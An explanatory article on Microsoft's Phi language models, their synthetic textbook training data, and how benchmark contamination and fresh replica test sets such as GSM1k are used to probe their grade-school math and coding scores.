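# Microsoft's Phi models, synthetic textbook data and accuracy on fresh grade-school math problems

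## What a fresh math test can show about a language model

Phi is a family of small language models that Microsoft has released since June 2023. A language model learns to continue text by predicting the next word, and its size is the number of its parameters, the values that training adjusts. Microsoft trained Phi heavily on synthetic data, which is text written by another language model, much of it in the style of textbooks and exercises. The first model, phi-1, writes computer code. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, gave it 1.3 billion parameters and trained it on selected web pages plus textbooks and exercises generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Phi-2 had 2.7 billion parameters. *Small but Significant* (2025) reports that it scored 56.7 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 academic subjects, while the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 54.8. Phi-3 followed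 in April 2024 in three sizes, which *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025) gives as 3.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) introduced the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 that December in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, and most of its training data is synthetic. Microsoft has begun to replace Phi models in its own products, and in November 2026 it swapped Phi-4-mini for a newer model in its Edge browser, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*.

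When a small model outscores one several times its size, its training data may be better to learn from, or the data may resemble the test. For Phi, much of the debate over which explanation is right has focused on a set of grade-school arithmetic problems.

### GSM8K

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI published in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Roughly 7,500 of the problems are for training, and 1,319 form the test set. Each problem takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division to solve. Paid writers composed the problems by hand, and Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% contain an error that breaks the problem.

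In one of the simplest problems, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many cookies does each person get? Four batches of two dozen make 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, or 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, so each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6.

Scoring programs usually check only the final number, here 6, but writing out the steps helps a model get it right. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final number, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

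In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues estimated from a rough trend line that a model would need ten quadrillion parameters to reach 80% on GSM8K through ordinary training on its training problems. *TinyGSM* (2023) reported that a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Phi reached 81.5% using a different method, which included a large set of synthetic word problems with solutions in Python. This result illustrates why people both admire and distrust synthetic data.

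### How test problems get into training data

GSM8K is public, and developers train language models on text from the public web, so its test problems can end up in training data. Abdin and colleagues note that variants of some benchmark test sets appear on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Developers also legitimately train on GSM8K's official training problems, and *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that GPT-4's training included them. GPT-4 served as a teacher model for Phi, meaning a larger model that writes synthetic data for a smaller one. A teacher trained on GSM8K problems may well write exercises that resemble them.

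Text from a teacher model can even contain reworded test items. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) identifies several cases in CodeAlpaca, a set of coding exercises that a GPT model generated. Developers usually decontaminate training text by searching it for long runs of words that also occur in the test and deleting what they find, but this misses reworded items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of coding problems in which a training text matched a test item in substance but not in wording. They ran the filters from several published model releases on these pairs, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

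Verbatim leaks of test problems also persist. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four recent models by having them answer benchmark questions and then keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test problems with their answers, none of which were in the prompt. A DeepSeek model reproduced 0.8%. Counting every reproduced problem as wrong lowers the ERNIE model's GSM8K score from 91.2% to 17.2%. This adjustment is harsh, since the model could presumably have solved some of those problems unaided, but it shows that a high raw score can be weak evidence of math ability.

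Outsiders can rarely inspect a company's training data, so they look for a test that the data cannot contain. One such test is a fresh replica set, made of newly written problems that match a benchmark's style and difficulty but reuse none of its items. Phi's developers, Abdin and colleagues, call fresh data "the surest way to guard against overfitting".

This method follows earlier work in image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs name the object in a photograph. They drew new photographs from the same source and had workers label them under the original instructions. Programs that researchers had refined for almost a decade were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large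 Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied the method to GSM8K with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that people wrote for the company Scale AI.

### The accuracy gap

The accuracy gap is a model's accuracy on the public benchmark minus its accuracy on the fresh replica set, in percentage points. Suppose a model solves 1,055 of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K and 892 of the 1,205 in GSM1k. Its accuracies are 80.0% and 74.0%, a gap of 6.0 points. For a model at this level and sets of this size, the standard error of the gap is about 1.7 points. A 2-point gap in a single model could therefore easily be due to chance, but a 6-point gap is hard to explain that way.

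Recht and colleagues split the gap into parts. Write A(S) for accuracy on the public test set and A(S′) for accuracy on the replica. Each set is a sample from some endless supply of possible problems, and A(D) and A(D′) stand for the accuracy the model would have on the whole of each supply. Then:

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

An experiment measures only the sum of the three brackets. The first is overfitting, which is large when a model does better on the published problems than on others of the same kind. The second is any systematic difference between the two sources of problems, such as one being harder. The third is chance variation in which problems were drawn for the new set.

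### Four causes of a gap

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close rewordings of them, in a model's training data. It can raise the model's score on those items and so widen the gap between its scores on the original test and a fresh one, but it doesn't always. Zhang and colleagues found almost no gap in the Llemma models, even though the models' training data included a few GSM8K problems.

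Benchmark-style training uses problems that resemble the benchmark in form and topic but include none of its test items. The prompt used to generate *TinyGSM*, for example, gives a language model one grade-school math problem and asks for ten similar ones. Such training produces a gap between scores on the public test and its replica when the training problems resemble the public test more closely. In coding, *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) finds that popular synthetic training sets consistently resemble two long-public tests more closely than they resemble a newer one, LBPP.

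Developers can also create a gap between GSM8K and fresh-test scores without changing the training data, if they choose the final model by its GSM8K score. Training produces many saved versions of a model, and some will do well on GSM8K by luck. If ten versions would each solve 75% of such problems in the long run, and their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 77% on the GSM8K test set but about 75% on a replica. Saved versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect is probably smaller.

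Finally, scores may drop because the replica is harder than the original test. Recht and colleagues settled on this explanation for ImageNet. Their new test barely changed the ranking of the programs, and each point of progress on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If years of tuning had only made programs better at the old photographs, the later programs should have lost the most.

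A year later, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed how a careful replica can end up harder than the original. Recht and colleagues had matched their photographs to the originals by the share of workers who agreed with the label, using about ten workers per image. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues compare this to sorting coins. If you flip many fair coins ten times each, a few will come up heads every time and look like two-headed coins. In the same way, some ambiguous photographs had passed for clear ones. With 40 workers per image, agreement averaged 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new. After correction for this bias, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

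The number of steps in a word problem and the size of its answer are only rough guides to its difficulty. Zhang and colleagues describe their set and GSM8K as "highly similar, but not identically distributed".

One remedy is to judge each model against others. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, run a group of reference models on both tests and fit a curve that predicts the benchmark score from the replica score. The quantity of interest is then

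δ = actual benchmark score − benchmark score the curve predicts

*ConStat* gives the example of a model that scores 60% on the replica. The curve predicts that it will score 37% on the original, but it scores 72%, so δ is 35 points. With this method, a replica that is harder for all models no longer counts against any of them. The weakness is that nobody can be sure the reference models are uncontaminated. The twenty in *ConStat* include Phi-2 and Phi-3. Inflated scores among the reference models make the method less likely to flag a model.

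### What each side expects

Phi's developers hold that synthetic exercises teach skills that transfer. In support, Abdin and colleagues argue that a person who writes up a math solution may put the final answer first, after working it out elsewhere. A model trained on that text has to predict the answer before it has seen any reasoning. Text from a language model has no such jumps, because the model produced each word from the words before it. They call this effect "spoonfeeding". The developers also stress the breadth of their data. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that they generated about 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of textbook-like text from 20,000 topics for phi-1.5, the second model in the family. The stated aim was to teach common-sense reasoning and general knowledge, which is much broader than any one test.

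If they are right, Phi should do about as well on new problems as on old ones. Any drop in accuracy should be no larger than it is for comparable models trained on organic data, meaning text that people wrote. Phi should also still be able to solve the problems when their format changes.

The critics argue that a teacher model brings benchmark-style problems into the training data, even if nobody intends it. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* makes this argument about code. There are only so many short, self-contained exercises of the kind that tests use, and millions of synthetic ones may cover most of them. If they do, a test score can't show whether a model has memorized its exercises or understood them. A synthetic pipeline may also hide real leakage, for example if somebody gives the teacher test items to imitate.

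If the critics are right, the result should depend on what the exercises cover. If the exercises closely resemble the published GSM8K problems, Phi's accuracy should drop more than that of its peers on a replica of the test. If they cover the whole genre, Phi should do equally well on GSM8K and the replica, and lose accuracy only when the problems change in form. The critics' view is therefore harder to refute with a replica than the opposing view, because it is consistent with either result.

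### What a replica cannot detect

A replica deliberately copies the benchmark's format, so practice on that format can raise a model's scores on both sets. Suppose a model scores 60% on both GSM8K and the replica, and both scores rise to 80% after its developers add a million GSM8K-style word problems to its training data. The gap between the scores is still zero, which does not show whether the model now reasons better or has become used to one kind of question.

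Gains of this size do occur. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 models from before and after November 2023. The newer models scored 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computing power. The researchers then gave every model the same further training on about 600,000 math problems, and the lead shrank to half a point. In a second experiment, they gave such training only to older models, which then scored 22 points higher than the untreated versions. Most of the newer models' lead therefore seems to come from earlier practice at the task. The researchers do not regard such practice as cheating. They compare it to training at altitude for a race at altitude, and they recommend giving every model the same preparation before comparing them.

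A replica of a benchmark can fail to detect that a model was trained on leaked items. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on half the items of MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning, and tested it on both halves. The unseen half works as an ideal replica because it comes from the same source. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on each half, whether the training used exact copies or reworded versions, so comparing the halves would have shown little or no gap. Accuracy did not change on a related detective-puzzle test, but that comparison is weak because the model was already close to guessing there before the training. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, training on exact copies added 17 points on the seen half and 9 on the unseen half, so a replica would have revealed only 8 points of the 17-point gain.

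A gap of zero on fresh math problems therefore does not refute Phi's critics, nor does a positive gap prove that test items leaked. A positive gap could also come from a fresh test that is harder than the original, a lucky choice of final model, or training exercises that resemble the public set more than the fresh one. To separate these explanations further, researchers have to change the form of the problems or use a different test of the same skill. For GSM8K, Dekoninck and colleagues use MathQA, another collection of word problems, as the different test. If a model loses accuracy only on MathQA, they consider this the mildest kind of inflation, but they urge caution because small differences between the two tests can also shift a model's score.

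## 2023: the textbook recipe and the first dispute over contamination

Before building phi-1, Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft read random samples of the public Python code used to train other models and thought much of it was poor teaching material. Many files made no sense without other files, and many did little more than set constants or arrange buttons on a screen. The researchers guessed that a language model, like a student, would learn more from text that is clear, self-contained and balanced. They put together phi-1's training data with this in mind, and the later Phi models build on the same recipe.

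### How Microsoft made phi-1

Most of the data, about 6 billion tokens, is code selected from the web. The researchers started with more than 35 million Python samples from The Stack, a public collection of code, and from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 of these samples by how much they would teach a student learning basic coding. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict these ratings and used it to select the useful samples from the rest.

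To see whether the selection helped, they trained models of 350 million parameters and tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems from OpenAI. Each problem gives the start of a function and a description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and a program runs the code to check it. Accuracy leveled off at 12.2% with unselected code but reached 17.7% with selected code, in fewer than half as many training steps.

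Gunasekar and colleagues added to this data just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks written by GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301). A model given the same prompt repeatedly tends to write nearly the same textbook, so they varied the topic and the intended audience. The small model's accuracy rose to 20.1% with the textbooks included.

The last ingredient is a set of about 880,000 coding exercises, roughly 180 million tokens, which GPT-3.5 also wrote. Each exercise describes a function and then gives the solution, and the researchers kept the set varied by prescribing the functions' names. They gave the exercises the same form as HumanEval problems to prepare the model for completing functions from a description.

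Training began with about eight passes over the web code and textbooks, which took less than four days on eight processors. The resulting model, phi-1-base, scored 29% on HumanEval. Seven more hours of training on the exercises produced phi-1, which scored 50.6%. The researchers saved a version every 1,000 steps during this final stage and kept the best one, but do not explain how they judged this. If they chose the version with the highest HumanEval score, the 50.6% is slightly inflated by chance.

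Gunasekar and colleagues believe the exercises taught phi-1 more than a format. After the final stage of training, the model wrote much better programs with Pygame and Tkinter, two libraries for making games and windows, although the exercises used neither. The researchers suggest the exercises helped the model organize what it had already learned from the web code. They base this on a handful of worked examples rather than a count over many tasks.

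They also published counterexamples. Phi-1 succeeded in writing a neural network with three layers but failed when asked for four, though it tended to succeed again when the researchers put "import torch" in front of the request. Grammatical mistakes in a prompt also lowered its performance substantially. The researchers suspect that phi-1 has trouble with longer prompts because its exercises are mostly short. So phi-1 had learned some skills beyond those in its exercises, but it could use them only when a request roughly resembled its training data.

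### Phi-1.5 and Phi-2 on GSM8K

Phi-1.5, which followed in September 2023, was the first Phi model that Microsoft tested on grade-school math. It has the same size and design as phi-1. Its training data combines phi-1's 7 billion tokens with roughly 20 billion new synthetic tokens on 20,000 topics. The only non-synthetic data is the 6 billion tokens of selected code in phi-1's set. The model trained on 150 billion tokens, including repeats, and 80% of them came from the new material, so it went through that material about six times.

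*Textbooks Are All You Need II* says the developers put samples of web text into the teacher model's prompts to make its writing more varied. If a sample contained a GSM8K problem, the teacher could write an exercise modeled on it. The paper's description of the data does not mention any check for this. The paper also says that making good synthetic data takes "a deep understanding of knowledge gaps", but does not explain how the developers found the gaps. If they used benchmark scores to find them, each new round of topics would have moved the data closer to the benchmarks, even if nobody copied a problem.

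Phi-1.5 scored 40.2% on GSM8K. Its developers list scores of 14.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 50.9% for the 65-billion-parameter version of the first Llama. A variant of phi-1.5 that also trained on web text scored 44.6%.

Phi-1.5 had one attempt at each problem and saw no solved examples first. It also answered "via coding", writing a short Python program instead of working out the answer in words. For the cookie problem about Beth, a correct program could be as short as `result = 4 * 2 * 12 / 16`. The model has to find the right steps, but Python does the arithmetic. The developers' table puts the label "via coding" only beside Phi's scores, so the other models probably had to do their own arithmetic.

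Outsiders had trouble reproducing the score. In *Evaluating phi-1.5 on GSM8K*, the Hugging Face user hacky reported getting 30.6% with a standard public test program, after small changes to make it work. A Microsoft employee replied with part of the company's scoring code, which runs the model's program for up to two seconds, drops any decimals, and compares the result with the correct answer. A program that wrongly arrives at 18.7 therefore gets credit if the answer is 18, though such cases are probably rare. The employee did not include the prompt, which seems to matter more. In *Prompt for GSM8K evaluations*, another user, dayvidwang, wrote that every prompt they tried gave a much lower score than Microsoft's.

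This shows that the choice of test method can change phi-1.5's score by about 10 points, as much as many of the accuracy gaps that researchers later tried to explain. It is not evidence of contamination. Even at 30.6%, the model would score well above the much larger Llama 2.

Microsoft released Phi-2 on December 12, 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2023). It has twice as many parameters as phi-1.5 and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, counting repeated passes over a mixture of synthetic data and selected web text. Microsoft Research writes in its announcement, *Phi-2*, that it transferred the knowledge of phi-1.5 into the new model to speed up training, but gives no details of the method.

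Phi-2 scored 61.1% on GSM8K with a few-shot prompt, which showed the model eight solved problems before the new one. Mistral 7B, a French model with 7 billion parameters, scored 46.4%, and the versions of Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 34.2% and 64.1%. The developers write that Phi-2 beats the 70-billion version at "coding and math". By their own figures, it was 15 points ahead in coding but 3 points behind in math. The rise from 40.2% for phi-1.5 to 61.1% for Phi-2 is hard to interpret because the developers gave Phi-2 solved examples and phi-1.5 none.

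### Deleting the exercises that resemble HumanEval

The most careful check for contamination in this period concerns phi-1 and code. Seven hours of training on exercises raised the model's HumanEval score by more than 20 points, so the exercises might have contained test problems. Gunasekar and colleagues first looked for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, that appear in both. Four HumanEval problems shared a run of 13 words with some exercise, but inspection showed that all four were harmless overlaps in phrasing.

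The researchers considered this check too crude, so they also compared the code itself in two ways. They turned each piece of code into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measured the distance between embeddings. They also compared syntax trees, diagrams of a program's structure that leave out comments and variable names, so two programs with the same logic but different variable names have nearly the same tree. The researchers then deleted every exercise that was too similar to a HumanEval problem and repeated the final training stage with the rest.

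They tried four thresholds. The strictest definition of a match, a tree similarity of 0.95, removed 42,500 of the 879,500 exercises, or about 5%. The loosest, 0.8, removed 354,000, or about 40%, including many that only vaguely resemble the test problems. For comparison, they tested StarCoder, an open code model with 15.5 billion parameters. The table gives the results at these two thresholds and splits the HumanEval problems by whether the original exercises contained a close match.

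| Threshold | HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 after deletion | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 71 with a close match | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| 0.95 | 93 without | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| 0.95 | all 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |
| 0.8 | 116 with a close match | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| 0.8 | 48 without | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |
| 0.8 | all 164 | 50.6% | 45.1% | 41.5% |

Deleting the closest 5% of exercises did not change the overall score. Deleting 40% lowered it from 50.6% to 45.1%, a loss of nine problems. Since phi-1-base had scored 29% without any exercises, about three quarters of the improvement remained, so near-copies of HumanEval problems cannot account for most of it. Even the loss of nine problems may be due to the model having fewer exercises to learn from, rather than to the removal of near-copies. Deleting the same number of exercises at random would have separated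 these explanations, but the researchers do not report such a run.

At both thresholds, however, phi-1 beat StarCoder only on problems with a close match in the exercises. Those problems were easier for StarCoder too, but that does not explain why phi-1 was ahead only there. After the largest deletion, phi-1's lead shrank from 15 problems to 6, a margin that could easily be chance. Gunasekar and colleagues call the remaining lead large and conclude that contamination does not explain phi-1's performance. It seems safer to say that phi-1 roughly matched a model twelve times its size, which is still a striking result.

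The deletion also left about 525,000 exercises in the training data, each with a description of a short function and a solution. The experiment is therefore a good test for contamination but a poor test of how much phi-1 gained from benchmark-style training. Even if the deletion removed every exercise that resembled a particular HumanEval problem, phi-1 still trained on all the remaining exercises of the same general kind.

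### Fifty new coding problems

For their other check, Gunasekar and colleagues asked a separate team to write 50 new problems unlikely to occur in real programs or exercise books. The team had no access to the exercises or the finished model. One problem was to write a function that sorts two lists, joins them, squares every other entry, drops the entries below a threshold and removes duplicates. GPT-4 compared each solution with the expected logic and graded it from 0 to 10, so an almost correct program earned partial credit.

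| Model | Parameters | Trained on the exercises | HumanEval | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 16.1 billion | no | 29% | 38% |
| Replit | 2.7 billion | no | 22% | 37% |
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | no | 34% | 51% |
| phi-1-base | 1.3 billion | no | 29% | 37% |
| phi-1-small | 350 million | yes | 45% | 45% |
| phi-1 | 1.3 billion | yes | 51% | 52% |

Phi-1 led StarCoder by 17 points on HumanEval but by 1 point on the new problems, where StarCoder also overtook phi-1-small. These figures do not support Gunasekar and colleagues' claims that the new problems rank the models as HumanEval does and that phi-1 again scored significantly higher than StarCoder.

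The two columns use different scales, so the difference between a model's two scores isn't an accuracy gap. But every model was scored on the same two scales. The models that had not trained on the exercises scored 8 to 17 points higher on the new problems than on HumanEval, while phi-1 and phi-1-small gained almost nothing. This pattern would be expected if the exercises had raised HumanEval scores more than general coding ability. Partial credit could also produce it, because it adds more to the scores of models that often come close but fail. Fifty problems are also too few to measure such differences well.

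The same table contains the best early evidence that the exercises taught transferable skills. Training on them raised phi-1's score from 37% to 52% on problems that the team had designed to be unlike any exercise. Memorization is unlikely to explain that gain. Together, the two checks suggest that the exercises made phi-1 a better programmer, but that its HumanEval score overstated the improvement.

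### Why the code experiments don't settle the question for math

Phi-1 was a coding model, and Gunasekar and colleagues did not test it on GSM8K. Nearly all the text from which phi-1.5 could have learned grade-school math was in the 20 billion tokens added after phi-1. The developers did not report a similar experiment in which they deleted everything resembling GSM8K from those tokens and retrained the model.

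Such an experiment would also be harder to design for math. Programs with the same syntax tree usually solve the same problem, but word problems with the same steps may have nothing else in common, because GSM8K uses only four operations. Any story in which somebody multiplies three numbers and divides by a fourth has the same structure as the cookie problem about Beth. Filtering by structure would therefore delete much ordinary arithmetic practice, while filtering by wording would miss problems with the names and numbers changed.

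GSM8K contains an example of this. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, researchers at Berkeley and Shanghai Jiao Tong University point to a test problem about Emil, who is 19. When he turns 24, he will be half as old as his father and twice as old as his brother, and the problem asks for the sum of the father's and brother's ages now. A problem in the official training set is about Diane, who is 16 and will be half as old as Alex and twice as old as Allison when she turns 30. Both problems are solved the same way, though the answer is 50 for Emil's and 47 for Diane's. The researchers suspect that a model trained on such pairs mostly memorizes the solution, but they leave open whether the pairs should count as contamination.

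### The accusations of September 2023

Soon after phi-1.5 came out, the AI researcher Susan Zhang posted examples on social media in which the model solved math problems laid out as in the benchmark but made mistakes when the layout changed slightly. Zhang took this as a sign that phi-1.5 had memorized benchmark data, and the posts led to calls for Microsoft to publish the training data. That month Rylan Schaeffer also published *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need*, a satire that parodies the title of the phi-1 paper but offers no evidence about Phi's training data.

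Susan Zhang's examples are a reason for suspicion, but they have more than one possible explanation. A change in the layout of test problems may well cause failures in a model that memorized them, but also in one that never saw the test and was trained mostly on exercises with a uniform layout. Phi-1 had already shown this weakness on requests for neural network code, where memorized test items were not the likely cause. A few examples also aren't enough to determine how often the model fails, or whether other models of its size fail less.

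A common way to look for memorized problems is to cut a test question off partway and see whether the model completes it. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination* warns that this method can mislead in both directions, because a model may complete a question it never saw in training, and a model trained on reworded questions will not reproduce the original wording.

Access to the training data could have settled much of this dispute, but Microsoft kept the data private. When a Hugging Face user called monology asked about it in *Plans to release the training dataset?*, the developers replied that they were "not able to release the dataset at the moment" and suggested two public imitations. These are of little use here, because searching them cannot reveal what was in Microsoft's data. Gunasekar and colleagues had also left out some details of how they generated phi-1's data, for what they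 called proprietary reasons.

### Reworded test problems

In November 2023, *Catch me if you can!* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues) described a model with 13 billion parameters that had been trained, as a demonstration, on reworded benchmark test questions. The model matched GPT-4 on three major benchmarks, and a standard decontamination check did not detect the reworded questions.

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination* sets out a procedure in which a strong language model rewords a test question and a filter checks the new version for long runs of words in common with the original. If the filter finds one, the model rewords the question again. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day and she eats three for breakfast. In the reworded version, the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day" and Janet "consumes three of them for her morning meal". Every number and every step is the same,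 but a filter that looks for runs of ten words finds no match.

Training on reworded test problems raised Llama 2's GSM8K score from 28.7% to 95.3% for the 13-billion-parameter model and from 14.6% to 86.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Training on the exact test problems gave 100%, so rewording them removed little of the benefit. The same method raised a 13-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, from 36.0% to 81.1%.

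The researchers proposed a stronger filter. For each test item, it uses embeddings to find the most similar training texts, then uses a model such as GPT-4 to check whether any of them rewords the item. They ran it on public training sets and found reworded test items in many of them. CodeAlpaca, the set of synthetic coding exercises, contained versions of 21 of the 164 HumanEval problems. The problem also occurs outside synthetic data. In MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, one test question is how many three-digit numbers are multiples of 11, and a question in the training set is how many are divisible by 11. The filter flagged 79 such cases in MATH.

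These results do not show that Phi's training data contained reworded GSM8K problems. The researchers deliberately reworded the test set and trained on the reworded problems. A teacher model that writes billions of tokens on thousands of topics might reproduce a few test problems by accident, but these would have a far smaller effect.

Yang and colleagues mention phi-1 as an example of the risk because its developers had found exercises that closely resembled HumanEval problems but that n-gram checks missed. To their credit, the developers had compared embeddings and syntax trees to guard against reworded items five months before Yang's study appeared. They had published nothing comparable for phi-1.5's math data.

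When Microsoft Research announced Phi-2 in December, it responded to the general charge of contamination by acknowledging that many public benchmarks "might leak into the training data" and referring readers to the deletion experiment with phi-1. That experiment covered 180 million tokens of Python exercises and one coding test. Microsoft trained Phi-2 on a far larger and more varied mixture that included web text, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether contamination affected the model's 61.1% score on GSM8K.

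The developers also reported testing Phi-2 on several of Microsoft's internal datasets and tasks. On average, Phi-2 did better than Mistral 7B, which did better than the Llama 2 models. Private tests are a sensible response to the charge of contamination, but Microsoft did not describe the tests, publish the scores, or say whether any involved grade-school math. A month earlier, Yang and colleagues had called for fresh, one-time exams that everyone could use to compare models.

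## May 2024: GSM1k and its first results for Phi

On May 1, 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers, posted the first version of their paper on GSM1k. GSM1k was a fresh grade-school math exam of the kind Yang and colleagues had called for six months earlier. Microsoft had released Phi-3 the month before, so Zhang and colleagues could test the newest Phi model as well as the older ones.

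### How people wrote the new problems

People wrote all of GSM1k without help from language models. According to *Math*, Scale AI's own account of the project, the company screened 44 writers and the work took three weeks. The team included grade-school math teachers.

For each task, a writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. The official GSM8K solutions mark each calculation for a calculator program, so the researchers estimated a problem's steps by counting these marks. They then requested one-step, two-step and longer problems in the same proportions as in GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues warn that the count is rough because some solutions are marked inconsistently.

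Writers had to use only the four basic operations and make every answer a positive whole number. They could not paraphrase the examples or use the same premise twice, and anyone caught using a chatbot risked removal from the project.

In one of the 50 problems the researchers published, Bellemere owns an orchard of 50 trees, each with 80 tangerines, and wants to sell 600 tangerines at a market. If she picks the same number from every tree, how many are left on each? She picks 600 ÷ 50 = 12 per tree, which leaves 80 − 12 = 68. All 50 answers are correct, though the wording of the problems is sometimes clumsy.

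Reviewers checked each problem, and then a separate group solved it without seeing the answer. If the answers differed, the researchers threw the problem out. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this second solve, and 1,375 of those passed a final quality audit. The second solve removed about a third of the problems. Some must have been wrong or ambiguous, but others were probably just hard, since solvers are more likely to make mistakes on hard problems.

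The last step was to match the size of the answers. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than those in GSM8K, and earlier research had found that language models do worse with larger numbers even when the problem is otherwise the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore discarded another 170 problems, which left 1,205. The first version of their paper gives the total as 1,250.

The researchers kept the set private apart from the 50 samples. They promised to release it by June 2025, or earlier if three open models of different origins reached 95%. GSM1k was guaranteed to be fresh for the Phi models of 2024, but it no longer is for new models, because the problems are now on Hugging Face as Scale AI's *gsm1k*. Anyone can download those Phi models, so the researchers could test them without sending the problems to Microsoft. To test GPT-4 and Claude, they had to send the problems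 to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Checks that the two sets are equally hard

Zhang and colleagues ran three checks to see whether GSM1k was harder than GSM8K.

In the first check, 19 people who had not worked on the problems were shown sets of four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem, and earned a reward for finding the odd one out. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. That is about 263 correct picks instead of 241, a difference that chance would produce roughly one time in nine. The new problems evidently look like the old ones, but they could still differ in difficulty, so this check is better evidence of similar style and topic than of similar difficulty.

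The second check measured difficulty more directly. Fourteen people solved as many GSM8K problems as they could in 15 minutes, and the researchers repeated the exercise with GSM1k. On average, people solved 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GSM1k is about as hard as GSM8K, or slightly easier, so difficulty probably can't explain a large drop in accuracy.

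This is a lot to conclude from so few people. They solved a total of about 57 problems from GSM8K and 61 from GSM1k. The standard deviations were 0.93 and 1.11 problems per person, so if the two rounds count as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.5 fewer problems per person on GSM1k to 1.1 more. People could be anywhere from 12% slower to 27% faster on the new problems. Scale AI gives the number of solvers as 20 rather than 14, but a few more people would not change this range much. The test also measures speed, and a misleading phrase that barely slows a person down might still cause a model to fail.

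For the third check, the researchers tested two language models whose training data was too old to contain GSM8K. GPT-2 XL solved 2.1% of GSM8K and 1.7% of GSM1k, and GPT-NeoX-20B solved 5.9% and 5.6%. These scores are too low to show whether GSM1k is modestly harder. If it were hard enough to lower a model's score from 55% to 50%, then under the logistic model that test designers often use, GPT-NeoX-20B would fall only from 5.9% to 4.9%, a drop that chance could easily hide. High scores have a similar problem, since a model at 91% would fall only to 89%.

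Models that score in the 70s are more informative, because a difference of this size would lower their scores by about 4 points. In the first results, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 lost 0.7 points, Google's Gemini Pro lost 0.2, and DBRX, an open model from Databricks, lost 1.3. These small drops are better evidence than any of the three checks that GSM1k is not much harder in general. It could still be harder in some way that mainly affects small models.

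*Excess Separability* (2026) proposes checking the matching independently by testing whether a classifier can tell the two sets apart by superficial features alone. If the classifier does no better than chance, the matching worked.

### The first scores

Zhang and colleagues tested every model with the same program and a prompt containing five solved problems, drawn at random from GSM8K's training set for each question. The program took the last number in the model's response as its answer. The researchers did not tune the prompt for each model, so some scores are lower than those the developers reported. Phi-2, for example, scored 56.9% on GSM8K, while Microsoft had reported 61.1% with eight examples.

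The table shows the first results for Phi and a selection of other models. The gaps are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 78.2% | 68.4% | 9.8 |
| Phi-2 | 56.9% | 49.5% | 7.4 |
| Phi-3-mini-128k | 74.2% | 68.3% | 5.8 |
| "phi-1" | 32.4% | 27.6% | 4.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 85.9% | 76.0% | 9.9 |
| Mistral Small | 79.0% | 71.8% | 7.2 |
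| Mistral 7B | 38.1% | 35.3% | 2.9 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 89.6% | 87.6% | 2.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 53.7% | 51.6% | 2.1 |
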